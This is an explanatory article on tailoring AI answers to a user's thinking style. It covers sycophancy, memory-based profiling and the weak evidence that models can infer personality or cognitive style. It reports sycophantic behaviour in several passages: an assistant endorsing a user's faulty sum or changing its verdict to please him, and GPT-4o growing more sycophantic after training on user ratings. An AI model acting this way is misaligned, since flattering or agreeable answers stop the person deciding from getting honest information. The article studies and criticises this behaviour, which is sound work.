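# Personalising AI responses to a user's thinking style: matching, contradiction and sycophancy

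## What does it mean for an AI to adapt to how a person thinks?

Personalisation means changing an AI model's answers based on information about the user. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT do this routinely, carrying a person's job, tastes and earlier questions from one conversation into the next. Some systems also try to fit their answers to the user's cognitive style, or thinking style, which is their habitual way of taking in information and making decisions. A person's dominant style is the one they rely on most, such as analysis rather than intuition. An assistant can match that style or work against it.

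### Three replies to one question

Suppose a man in Leeds is offered a job in Bristol. His take-home pay would rise by £400 a month and his rent by £250, and moving would cost £1,800. He types these figures into a chatbot, mentions nothing else, and asks whether he should accept.

To match his thinking style, the AI replies in the style he already favours. It puts the figures in a table, calculates that he would be £150 a month better off and would recover his moving costs after twelve months, adds a line for the pension contributions he forgot, and concludes that the offer is worth taking.

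In a balancing reply, the AI does the same sums and gets the same result. It then asks about things he has left out, such as whether his partner could find work in Bristol and whether he would enjoy the job. It does not argue against the move.

In a contrarian reply, the AI disagrees with him on purpose. It may argue against the view he seems to lean towards and tell him to stay in Leeds, or argue against his way of deciding and tell him that a budget is no basis for choosing where to live.

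To balance a person's thinking, an AI has to guess what they haven't considered, and the guess can be wrong. A man who asks only about money may have already settled everything else with his family. Scientific American's *How introverted or extroverted you are may influence how you use AI* traces the idea of balancing to the psychiatrist Carl Jung, who worried about people in whom one psychological orientation becomes too dominant. On this view, an introvert might use a chatbot to put half-formed thoughts into words, while an extravert, who already talks plenty, might tell it to stop producing ideas and ask questions.

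### Manner, arguments and conclusion

A chatbot can adapt the manner of an answer, the arguments in it, or the conclusion. Style-based personalisation changes only the manner, so one user might get the case for Bristol in clipped sentences and another might get the same case in chatty ones. "Style" here means how the chatbot communicates, not how the user thinks. Context-based personalisation uses facts about the user to decide which arguments to stress and how to frame them. A parent might hear about schools first, and a keen saver about the pension.

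In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked people to rank three shares and had an AI argue for a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance. They varied the AI's manner and framing independently while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. Only framing, the context-based kind of adaptation, reliably changed people's rankings, so the choice of arguments deserves some care even when the recommendation stays the same.

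Adapting the conclusion is more dangerous. Whether Bristol is a good move depends on the job, the two cities and the man's circumstances. The advice should change with those circumstances, and a sick parent in Leeds could well change the answer. But his liking for figures and his hope of hearing "yes" are not reasons for or against moving. If they change the verdict, he can no longer learn much about the move from it.

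Suppose he thinks the move is equally likely to be good or bad, and that an assistant endorses 90 per cent of good moves and 30 per cent of bad ones. Its "yes" should then raise his confidence that the move is good to 75 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). Now suppose the assistant detects that he wants a "yes", and endorses 90 per cent of bad moves as well. Its "yes" leaves him at 50 per cent, where he began, and he has no easy way of noticing because the answer reads the same. An assistant that always opposes him is equally uninformative, since it would answer "no" whatever the facts were. A model with epistemic independence does neither, because its assessment does not depend on who the user is or what they want to hear.

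OpenAI (2025) includes this principle in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The facts in an answer to an objective question must stay the same however the user phrases it. The assistant may empathise with a user's stance, but it should not change its own solely to agree. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* similarly proposes that, for choices like the Bristol one, the assistant should state its disagreement, give a reason and move on, leaving the decision to the user.

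Manner and substance are harder to separate in practice. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for style personalisation, lists "defers to the user" and "challenges user assumptions" as attributes of style, alongside "formal" and "verbose". A user who picks a deferential style is also choosing something about the content. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026), a commentary by two people who work in academic publishing, describes an assistant that first learns a researcher's preferred format and gradually begins to select evidence and caveats according to the same preferences. One of them became concerned about this through intensive daily use of personalised AI, the other through designing AI workflows for research and publishing.

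### Style, ability, personality and opinion

*Cognitive Style Shaped by Framing* (Selart, 2026) describes cognitive style as a habitual and preferred way of thinking, perceiving, remembering and solving problems. It is how a person performs a task, which is different from how well they perform it (intelligence) and from their personality and opinions. More ability is better, but no style is best for every task.

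| | What it describes | The man with the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive style | How he habitually goes about deciding | He lists the costs before anything else |
| Ability | How well he performs a task | He can work out what a pension contribution will be worth in thirty years |
| Personality | How he tends to feel and behave across situations | He makes friends easily in a new place |
| Opinion | What he believes about a particular matter | He thinks that rents in Bristol will fall |

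Systems often confuse these, partly because a chatbot has little except text to go on and the same text can have several causes. A short message full of figures may come from an analytical thinker, someone trained in accounting, or someone in a hurry. For example, *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) evaluates a system whose "cognitive_style" category consists largely of readability scores and sentence lengths, which measure writing. *Cognitive-Level Adaptive Generation via Capability-Aware Retrieval and Style Adaptation* (2025) aims to align answers with "user cognition", but much of what it adapts is the difficulty of the content, which is a matter of ability and knowledge.

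Psychologists also have trouble telling cognitive style from personality, and they disagree about whether styles are stable and measurable at all. Cuneo, Antonietti and Mohr (2018), in *Unkept promises of cognitive styles*, point out that questionnaires for the two contain similar items. For example, a personality inventory includes "I am not a very methodical person", and a cognitive style questionnaire includes "I find detailed, methodical work satisfying".

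This confusion affects the advice a chatbot gives. If it mistakes a man's lack of financial training for an intuitive thinking style, it may talk to him about his feelings when he needs pensions explained. If it mistakes his opinion about rents for a thinking style, it will treat a belief that may be wrong as a preference to respect.

### How information about a user reaches the model

According to The Scholarly Kitchen, the software around a model often gathers personal material when a request arrives and gives it to the model with the question. Personalisation does not usually involve retraining the model on each user.

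The user writes some of that material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as direct guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. The man in Leeds might write "be brief and show me the numbers".

Another part comes from a user profile, a short description of the user that the model reads before answering. The user may write it, or software may distil it from past chats. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a guide for developers, shows how to build one for a travel assistant:

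1. The software stores a record of the user. Part of it is fixed fields, such as home city and preferred tone, and part is short dated notes.
2. When a session starts, the software inserts this record into the system prompt, the text that the model reads ahead of the user's first message.
3. During the conversation the model saves new notes about preferences that look durable.
4. After the session, a separate process merges the new notes into the old ones, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts.
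5. The next session starts from the updated record.

OpenAI warns that merging is the most error-prone stage because it can promote a speculative note into long-term memory. Most of the sample notes are about things like aisle seats and high floors, but one records that the user "generally likes to compare options side-by-side", which is close to a note about thinking style.

ChatGPT now builds much of its profile of a user without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations and revises what it has stored, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later becomes a note about a past one. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reported on a study of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного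 користувача* adds that the entries came from 65 users, that the system created 96 per cent of them unprompted, and that 52 per cent contained psychological characteristics. Some were guesses, as when one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana and the system recorded that the user loves Nirvana. OpenAI has changed the memory system since the researchers collected their data.

Unlike a profile, retrieved memories come from searching past material for passages relevant to the current question. The search might find a chat from March in which the man asked about flats in Bristol. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT does this when it is likely to improve a response, and on some plans it can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can see a summary of what the system remembers and some of the sources behind an answer, but neither is complete.

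An AI can also adapt to what a person has said earlier in the same conversation. If the man mentions that he has already given notice to his landlord, that remark can affect every later answer in the chat, with or without a stored memory.

Training on user feedback is less direct and changes the model for everyone. A developer can turn users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward signal and train the next version to produce answers that score well. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, and *SpecEval* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the added signal made the model more sycophantic. This is not strictly personalisation, because it uses no individual profile. But it can make a model generally eager to please, and the model can then use a profile to work out what will please a particular user.

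### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the case does not warrant it. If the man says that he will recover his moving costs in twelve months, he is right, and a model that agrees is not being sycophantic. But he might say four and a half months, having divided £1,800 by his £400 pay rise and forgotten the extra rent. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with this answer when it would have got the sum right for anyone else.

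*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes genuine agreement from sycophantic agreement. In both cases the model repeats the user's claim, but the agreement is genuine if the claim is correct and sycophantic if it is wrong. The paper considers only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because otherwise mistakes made from ignorance would be mistaken for sycophancy. It treats direct praise of the user as a separate behaviour.

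Many questions, including those about a job, have no *y\** to compare an answer with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning failure to challenge a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. If the man says he would like to live nearer his sister, there is nothing to correct. The scheme also marks the opposite error, strongly challenging a valid claim, which a contrarian assistant would often make.

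*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, claims or self-image, as when a chatbot praises the man's faulty sum. Perspective sycophancy is excessive framing of information from the user's own viewpoint. A chatbot may show this if it describes Bristol entirely in terms of pay and rent because that is how he looks at things, even if it endorses nothing he said. The researchers acknowledge that how much framing is excessive is a value judgement.

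*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for sycophancy with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or an assumption; the model shifts towards it; and the shift damages the answer's epistemic integrity, for example its factual grounding, its scrutiny of premises or its coverage of relevant alternatives. Politeness and stylistic adaptation alone do not count as a shift. The test is new and has been piloted on only 48 items, but it is useful for judging the matching reply. A table of costs is clearly not sycophantic by this test, but a recommendation to move that silently accepts his assumption that only money counts could be, even if every figure is right.

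### Filter bubbles

A filter bubble forms when a system that selects what a person sees narrows the information and views they encounter. It usually takes many answers to form, whereas sycophancy can occur in one. A familiar example is a social media feed that shows people more of what they clicked on before. The Scholarly Kitchen argues that a personalised chatbot could go further, because it can compose new ideas in the user's own language and based on their assumptions.

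The selection can begin before the model has any evidence to summarise. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write its web searches, and gives the harmless example of using dietary preferences to search for restaurants. If it remembered that the man was interested in costs, it could also search for Bristol rents when he asked about life in Bristol. Each result might be accurate, but he would read only about the city's prices.

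### The dispute over adaptation

One reason for an AI to adapt is that a uniform answer serves some people badly. According to *Cognitive-Level Adaptive Generation via Capability-Aware Retrieval and Style Adaptation*, the content can be too complex or too simple for what they understand, or its structure and tone can get in the way. Knowing the user's circumstances helps too. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a photographer asks what to buy for an underwater flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the photographer to check compatibility. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the camera and housing. OpenAI chose this example itself, but the second answer is clearly more useful.

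Critics reply that personalisation can also reinforce what people already think. One, commenting on the article in The Scholarly Kitchen, suspected that companies keep chatbots agreeable by default because this makes people feel better about themselves and keep subscribing. OpenAI tells developers that personalisation builds trust with users and a "strategic moat" for the business. Another commenter defended bias, arguing that science has always needed people with strong and differing convictions, so a chatbot that reinforces each person's convictions does no harm as long as those convictions differ. That may be true in a research community, where rivals correct one another, but it is less reassuring for a man choosing a job, who has to live with his own mistake.

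Few of the critics want a return to uniform answers. Those writing in The Scholarly Kitchen want an assistant that adapts to how they work without changing the conclusions, and the disagreement is largely about whether a system can reliably do this. The travel assistant's note about comparing options side by side could lead a chatbot to put Leeds and Bristol in two columns, but it could also lead it to omit whatever does not fit in a column.

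## Can a system tell how a person thinks?

An assistant can adapt to a person's thinking style only if the style is stable enough to detect and shows in what the person types. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such styles are stable. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI can infer personality from what people type, and far less often whether it can infer thinking style.

### The main tests

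In 1948 the psychologists Herman Witkin and Solomon Asch described differences in how people perceive things and solve problems. Witkin distinguished field-dependent people, who take in a scene as a whole, from field-independent people, who easily separate an object from its surroundings. Researchers came to treat field independence as a sign of an analytical style and field dependence as a sign of an intuitive one. They later developed many other tests, most of them questionnaires.

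| Test | What the person does | What it aims to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Group Embedded Figures Test | Finds simple shapes hidden in complex drawings | Field independence |
| Kirton Adaption-Innovation Inventory | Rates statements such as "Is methodical and systematic" | Preference for more structure (adaption) or less (innovation) |
| Cognitive Style Index | Marks as true or false statements such as "I make many of my decisions on the basis of intuition" | Analysis against intuition, on one scale |
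| Need for Cognition Scale | Rates statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" | Enjoyment of effortful thinking |
| Rational-Experiential Inventory | Rates statements such as "I have a logical mind" and "I believe in trusting my hunches" | Reliance on analysis and on intuition, on two scales |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Solves short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer | Tendency to check a first impulse |
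| Myers-Briggs Type Indicator | Chooses between answers about habits and preferences | One of sixteen types, loosely based on Jung |

These tests define thinking style differently. The Cognitive Style Index puts analysis and intuition on a single scale, so a more analytical score is automatically a less intuitive one. The Rational-Experiential Inventory scores them separately, and a person can score high on both. Such a person has no dominant style of this kind for a chatbot to match or balance.

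The term "cognitive style" is also used for more than these tests measure. Cuneo and colleagues cite a count of 84 models of cognitive style. Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025), in *What Needs Attention?*, surveyed 238 software developers at GitHub and Microsoft and included confidence with computers and attitudes to risk among their "cognitive styles". A developer who wants a chatbot to detect cognitive style therefore has to decide which of these it should look for.

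### Do the tests measure style?

Most established tests give fairly consistent results. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. *Can Contextualization Increase Understanding During Man-Machine Communication?* reports 0.82 for the embedded figures test, and *Regulatory Focus, Motivation, and Their Relationship With Creativity Among Adolescents* found 0.74 to 0.77 for the three parts of Kirton's inventory. But a reliable test can still measure something other than style.

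The embedded figures test seems to measure ability. Someone with poor spatial skills, or who stops paying attention, finds fewer shapes and so counts as intuitive. When Cuneo and colleagues gave several tests to 107 students, scores on the embedded figures correlated at 0.35 with scores on a standard intelligence test, and at only 0.10 with the Cognitive Style Index, which supposedly measures the same thing. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

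The Cognitive Reflection Test has a similar problem. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. A person can get this wrong by trusting a first impulse or by being bad at arithmetic, and scores on the test correlate with numeracy and general intelligence.

The questionnaires overlap more with personality. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Cuneo and colleagues found that these traits, age and sex together accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in Cognitive Style Index scores, after correcting for measurement error. The figure rose to 77 per cent with a six-trait inventory. Conscientious and introverted people tended to score as analytical. In an earlier study of 129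 people, von Wittich and Antonakis found a similar overlap of 67 per cent for Kirton's inventory.

Newer tests have not clearly solved these problems. In *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023) tried six measures on 392 Czech participants. They dropped a questionnaire whose items did not fit together and a line-drawing test that overlapped with spatial ability. The other four measures timed people on tasks such as spotting a shape inside a larger figure (analytic) or judging whether two whole figures were identical (holistic).

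The correlation between different tests of the same style was 0.087, slightly lower than the 0.112 between different tests of opposite styles. This is evidence against analytic style being a single trait, because people who did well on one analytic test should then have done well on the others. Raw reaction times correlated more strongly across three of the tests, at 0.31 to 0.41. But within each of those tests, people who were fast on the analytic half were also fast on the holistic half, with correlations above 0.8, so raw times may mostly measure how quick people are in general.

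Researchers draw different conclusions from results like these. Von Wittich and Antonakis wanted to abandon the concept of cognitive style. Cuneo and colleagues prefer to replace the existing tests with better ones, while Lacko and colleagues still recommend some of the figure tests, with reservations. Even if the concept survives, developers currently have no agreed measure for checking a chatbot's estimate of a user's cognitive style.

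### The case against types

Another problem with Myers-Briggs and similar "thinking preference" tests is that they turn scores into categories. Most people score near the middle of a scale, where a small change moves them from one category to the other. A woman who scores 51 out of 100 for "thinking" over "feeling" gets the same label as someone who scores 90, even though she has more in common with someone who scores 49.

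Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the test divides people at the middle, and retest scores correlate at 0.8 with the originals. About 20 per cent of people (arccos(0.8)/π) would then change category on any one scale. A Myers-Briggs type combines four scales. If these are independent, only about 40 per cent of people (0.795⁴) would get the same type twice, even though each scale is fairly reliable.

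The personality researchers Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared Myers-Briggs with the Big Five in 1989. They found no evidence of distinct types, and each of the four scales correlated with one of the Big Five traits. A chatbot that stores only the label "thinking type" loses information that the underlying score would keep, such as whether the user was near the middle of the scale.

### Inferring style from words and behaviour

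A chatbot rarely has a user's test scores, so it has to work from what the user writes and does. The oldest method is to count words. A program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) calculates the share of words in a text that fall into categories such as pronouns or emotional words. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) used LIWC and a trained classifier on 747 ChatGPT conversations to score five communication styles, including how much users revealed about themselves and how much they focused on facts.

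LIWC also has a score for analytic thinking, which rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns and auxiliary verbs. "The cost of the move to Bristol" therefore scores higher than "I don't know if I'd like it there". The man with the job offer could easily write both within a minute. Word counts are easy to compute and anyone can inspect them, but like readability scores, they describe the writing rather than how the writer makes decisions.

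Other systems use behaviour outside the chat. In *LogToPersona* (2026), a language model receives a smartphone's record of when its owner sleeps, which apps they open, what they type and how far they are from home, and fills in a description of the owner. Such logs contain much more material than a few messages but are much more intrusive. The behaviour they record may also reflect a person's circumstances rather than how they think, as when someone is awake at 3 a.m. because of a baby.

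### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can also give a conversation to a language model and ask what the user is like. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested this on 566 Americans. Each exchanged fifteen messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and completed a 60-item personality questionnaire afterwards. The researchers instructed some of the chatbots to work out the user's personality without revealing it, some to get to know the user, and some only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the user from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five personality traits.

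On average, its ratings correlated with the questionnaire at 0.44 when the chatbot had probed for personality, 0.22 when it had tried to get acquainted, and 0.12 when it had acted as an assistant. The ratings and the questionnaire therefore shared about 20, 5 and 1 per cent of their variation (the square of each correlation). The assistant chats are the closest to how people normally use ChatGPT. In those chats, the correlations for conscientiousness, the trait most strongly linked to an analytical style, were 0.00 and 0.06.

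Peters and colleagues consider their results a lower bound, because the conversations were short, the prompts were simple and the participants had no real need for the chatbot's help. Later studies partly support this view. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, widely available models can predict people's personality at least as accurately as those closest to them. Friends and relatives also misjudge people, so a model could match their accuracy and still make many errors.

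Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, got much weaker results from 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Across three newer models, the highest correlation for any trait was 0.25. Telling the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate. Longer transcripts helped only up to about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), and the full interview gave weaker correlations.

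*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) reports the test closest to normal use. They collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 users and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels on each personality trait. The model did better than chance in several cases. For extraversion, using chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy was 44 per cent higher than the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, the model was right about 48 per cent of the time. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 60 per cent for traits such as agreeableness. These results are worrying for privacy because even a weak signal is useful to advertisers targeting millions of people, but they are less useful to an assistant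 that has to be right about one person.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

Language models tend to give stable answers, which can make their judgements look better than they are. When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, its conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly. But no model's conscientiousness scores had a correlation above 0.25 with people's own answers.

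Agreement between models has the same weakness. In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026), a model labelled users as low, medium or high on each of the Big Five traits, and the researchers checked the labels by having other models repeat the task. GPT-5.4 gave the same label 84 per cent of the time and never the opposite one. The researchers treat this as evidence that the labels are reliable, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about what, say, a conscientious person sounds like.

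360info describes a test of ChatGPT-4 on more than 2,400 student essays and the X feeds of nearly 300 users. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) gives the correlations from this work as about 0.25 to 0.40, and notes that the model's confidence scores were a poor guide to when it was right.

### Asking the user

An assistant can also assess personality by asking questions. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people hold twenty short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each about a question such as how they had handled a recent mistake. Personality scores based on the conversations correlated with those from a standard questionnaire, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, which is among the best results in this literature. The sample was small, and mostly young and educated. Few people would want to answer twenty questions about themselves before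 getting help with a task.

Participants rated the AI's profile and the questionnaire's profile as about equally accurate, at roughly 4 out of 5. But the two profiles agreed only moderately, so for some people at least one of them must have been very inaccurate. Showing users their profile and asking whether it looks right is good practice for other reasons, but it will not catch every error.

A system can also ask more directly what the person wants from a particular answer, though models do this less than they could. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on tasks where simulated users had preferences that the models could discover only by asking. The models could ask up to five questions but asked 1.42 on average. In 29 per cent of cases, their attempts to personalise fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. Real people might volunteer more than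 the simulated users did. Still, the man in Leeds can answer "Do you want me to check the sums or help you think about what you might be missing?" in a few seconds, and the system doesn't have to infer his personality first.

The alternative is to guess what the user is thinking, which is difficult for current models. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected people's accounts of their thoughts while they used chatbots, and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 infer those thoughts from the conversation. The models' guesses were rated from 1 to 5 for similarity to those accounts, and averaged 2.93 for why users had sent a message and 2.54 for how they had reacted to a reply. Part of the difficulty is that people can send the same message for different reasons.

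### Predicting a person's biases

Instead of assessing personality, a system could try to predict which mistakes a person is likely to make. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this with 1,648 people, each of whom talked to a chatbot and then made a choice. Three of the six choice problems tested the framing effect, in which rewording the options changes what people choose. The other three tested status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place.

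The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 each person's demographic details and asked it to predict their choice, with and without the preceding conversation. Including the conversation clearly improved accuracy on two of the six problems, from 47 to 63 per cent on a choice between public transport and a car, and from 62 to 76 per cent on an investment decision. It made little difference on the other four.

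When Pilli and Nallur replaced everything the participants had said with random text, accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the models mainly used the structure of the conversation, meaning what the chatbot had said and asked. The improvement therefore had little to do with the individual, and is weak evidence that a model can learn how someone decides by talking to them. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figures would have missed this, because a prediction can be right without using any knowledge of the person.

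### How often would a label be wrong?

A correlation is easier to interpret when converted into the chance that a system correctly classifies someone as above or below the median on a trait. If the scores follow a bell curve, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| What the AI used | Study | Correlation | Correct side of the median |
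|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant chats | Peters and colleagues | 0.12 | 54% |
| Getting-acquainted chats | Peters and colleagues | 0.22 | 57% |
| Interviews about recent experiences | Zhu and colleagues | 0.25 (best trait) | 58% |
| Chats that probed for personality | Peters and colleagues | 0.44 | 65% |
| Twenty guided conversations | Matšenas and colleagues | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |

These figures are for personality, and nothing suggests that cognitive style, which has weaker tests, would be easier to infer. A classifier that is right 70 per cent of the time would therefore be good, though many of its labels could still be wrong.

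Suppose that 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users rely mainly on intuition. The classifier correctly labels 70 per cent of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 70 per cent of the others unlabelled (its specificity).

- Of the 300 intuitive users, it labels 210 as intuitive and misses 90.
- Of the other 700, it wrongly labels 30 per cent as intuitive, which is also 210.
- It has now labelled 420 people as intuitive, and half of the labels are wrong.

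The mistakes are so common because people who are not intuitive outnumber those who are by more than two to one. The classifier's overall accuracy is 70 per cent, but a system that never labelled anyone as intuitive would do equally well. Raising specificity to 90 per cent without changing sensitivity would cut the false labels to 70, and three in four "intuitive" labels would be right.

The harm from a wrong label depends on how the assistant uses it. If the assistant only puts the summary before the table, the user loses almost nothing. Trying to balance the user's thinking style is riskier. The man in Leeds, for example, has already done the sums and ignored everything else. If the assistant wrongly labels him intuitive and asks him for more figures, it pushes him further towards the style he already overuses.

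### Style changes with the task

Even a correct label may apply to only some of what a person does. The man in Leeds may compare job offers on a spreadsheet but choose a flat because he likes the light. *Methodology of determining student's cognitive styles and its application for teaching physics* notes that the pattern of results on style tests changes with the type of task, and therefore introduces a test specifically for physics. According to Lacko and colleagues, some studies find cognitive styles to be stable, while others find that training can change them considerably.

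What people want from an answer changes too. *PrefDisco*, by Li and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who asks the same medical question twice. She wants technical terms when she is studying for an exam, but plain language when she is having an emergency herself. A profile that lists "prefers technical detail" would be accurate while she is studying but harmful during the emergency.

A person's way of thinking may still be stable on average. Someone who uses spreadsheets for most big decisions is probably more likely than others to use one for the next. But an average is a weak guide to a single conversation, and the current message often provides better evidence. If the man sends a table of costs, the assistant can see that he has thought about money this time, whatever he usually does.

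### Stereotypes

When a model has little information about a person, it may rely on associations with their age, sex or nationality. It could describe a retired nurse as intuitive and a young engineer as analytical before either had said anything about how they make decisions. Such guesses might be slightly better than chance across a population and still be unfair to the many people they don't fit.

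Some developers try to prevent this with instructions. The prompt in *Don't Box Me In* (2026), a system for adapting to users' cultures, instructs the model to base its scores on observable interaction style, not demographics, and to stay between 40 and 60 when the evidence is weak. Staying near the middle is sensible because it limits the effect of a poor guess. But the model may not follow these instructions, and spelling, slang and the subjects people ask about also reveal demographic clues.

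Developers can test for this by comparing errors across groups. Peters and colleagues did so and found that GPT-4 was about equally accurate for most groups. But it underestimated how conscientious people said they were, by 1.2 points on the five-point scale for older participants and 0.9 for younger ones. The researchers call these comparisons preliminary, though a difference of this size could lead a system to treat older users as less methodical, and perhaps less analytical, than they are.

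### Feedback loops

An assistant also influences the behaviour it interprets. In the study by Pilli and Nallur, some participants first answered a chatbot's simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare and remember details about several options. After the harder conversation, participants showed a much stronger framing effect on two of the three framing problems. A system that had only their choices to go on might classify these people as easily swayed by wording, even though its own questions had tired them out.

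The same can happen with style. Suppose the assistant classifies the man in Leeds as analytical from one message. It starts sending him tables and asking for figures, so he replies with figures, and it counts each reply as further evidence. After a month it has high confidence in that label, though it has gained no real evidence since the first message. The user can also influence the assistant. *Chameleon LLMs*, by Xing, Niu and Srivastava, found that a chatbot's apparent personality shifted in response to the user's in simulated conversations. If the two grow more alike, it becomes harder to tell which of them a trait came from.

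More conversation may not fix this, or even improve the first guess. Zhang, Liao and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues* that fewer rounds of conversation may be better for assessing personality.

One safeguard is to store guesses separately from facts. *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for chatbots, does this by checking whether the user said something or the system inferred it, and whether ten people shown the same message would agree. "I bought a car" counts as a fact, scores 0.60 to 0.70, and is protected in memory. "User is materialistic" counts as a tentative guess, scores 0.50 to 0.59, and is not protected. The numbers are arbitrary, but the distinction is useful. A system could also record which question prompted each piece of evidence, so that figures the man gave because the assistant asked for them would not count as a sign that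 he likes figures.

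## Does matching answers to a user's thinking style improve their reasoning?

The usual reason for matching answers to a user's thinking style is the matching hypothesis, which holds that people do better when information comes in the style they favour. "Better" could mean that they like the AI more, find it more persuasive, or reason better, for example by choosing the right option more often. Most studies measure liking or persuasion, but an AI that gives bad advice can score highly on both.

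### What would count as proof

Suppose researchers divide people into analytical and intuitive thinkers. They randomly give half of each group answers built around figures, and the other half answers that describe how each option might turn out. Everyone then makes the same set of decisions, all of which have a known right answer. If matching works, the average scores out of 100 might look like this:

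| | Answers with figures | Answers with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinkers | 70 | 60 |
| Intuitive thinkers | 55 | 65 |

Each group scores 10 points higher with its own kind of answer. Statisticians call this a crossover interaction, because the better format for one group is the worse format for the other. But the scores might look like this instead:

| | Answers with figures | Answers with descriptions |
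|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinkers | 75 | 60 |
| Intuitive thinkers | 65 | 60 |

Suppose figures help everybody. A researcher who tested only analytical thinkers would find that matching raised their scores by 15 points, and might recommend it. But intuitive thinkers would do worse with answers matched to their style, so it would make more sense to give everyone figures.

In the second table, figures help the analytical thinkers more, so thinking style still makes some difference. *The Generalist's Corner*, a review of learning-style theories, distinguishes evidence that supports such a theory from evidence that should change how people teach. A difference in how much each group benefits could support the theory, but there is little reason to give the groups different answers unless each does better with a different format.

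Wrong labels reduce any benefit from matching. If the groups in the first table are equally large, giving everyone the same format produces an average of 62.5, whichever format it is. Matching with perfect labels produces 67.5, a gain of 5 points. If 70 per cent of the labels are right, which is about the best researchers have managed for personality, the gain falls to 2 points. At 54 per cent, the estimate for ordinary assistant chats, the gain is 0.4 points.

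### Learning styles

Education researchers have tested the matching hypothesis the longest. Teaching textbooks often recommend fitting lessons to students' learning styles, most commonly by giving pictures to "visual" learners, speech to "auditory" learners and hands-on activities to "kinesthetic" learners. These styles concern how people take in information more than how they make decisions, so results from education apply only indirectly to a chatbot that matches its answers to a user's analytical or intuitive style.

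*Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) set out the standard of proof that researchers now use. A study must sort learners into at least two groups, randomly assign them to at least two kinds of teaching, give everyone the same test, and find that the teaching that works best for one group is not the best for another. Pashler and colleagues concluded that the evidence for matching teaching to learning styles did not meet this standard, but they did not claim to have refuted every version of the idea, since many had "simply not been tested at all".

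Later reviews disagree about whether matching helps on average. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, a short review from 2018, found no overall improvement in learning. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matched teaching raised results by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, however, running from 0.05, a negligible effect, to 0.57.

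In Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's review of 21 studies, only 26 per cent of the outcome measures showed a benefit from matching for at least two styles, as a crossover requires. Only five of the studies met the quality standards the reviewers applied. They concluded that the benefits were too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use.

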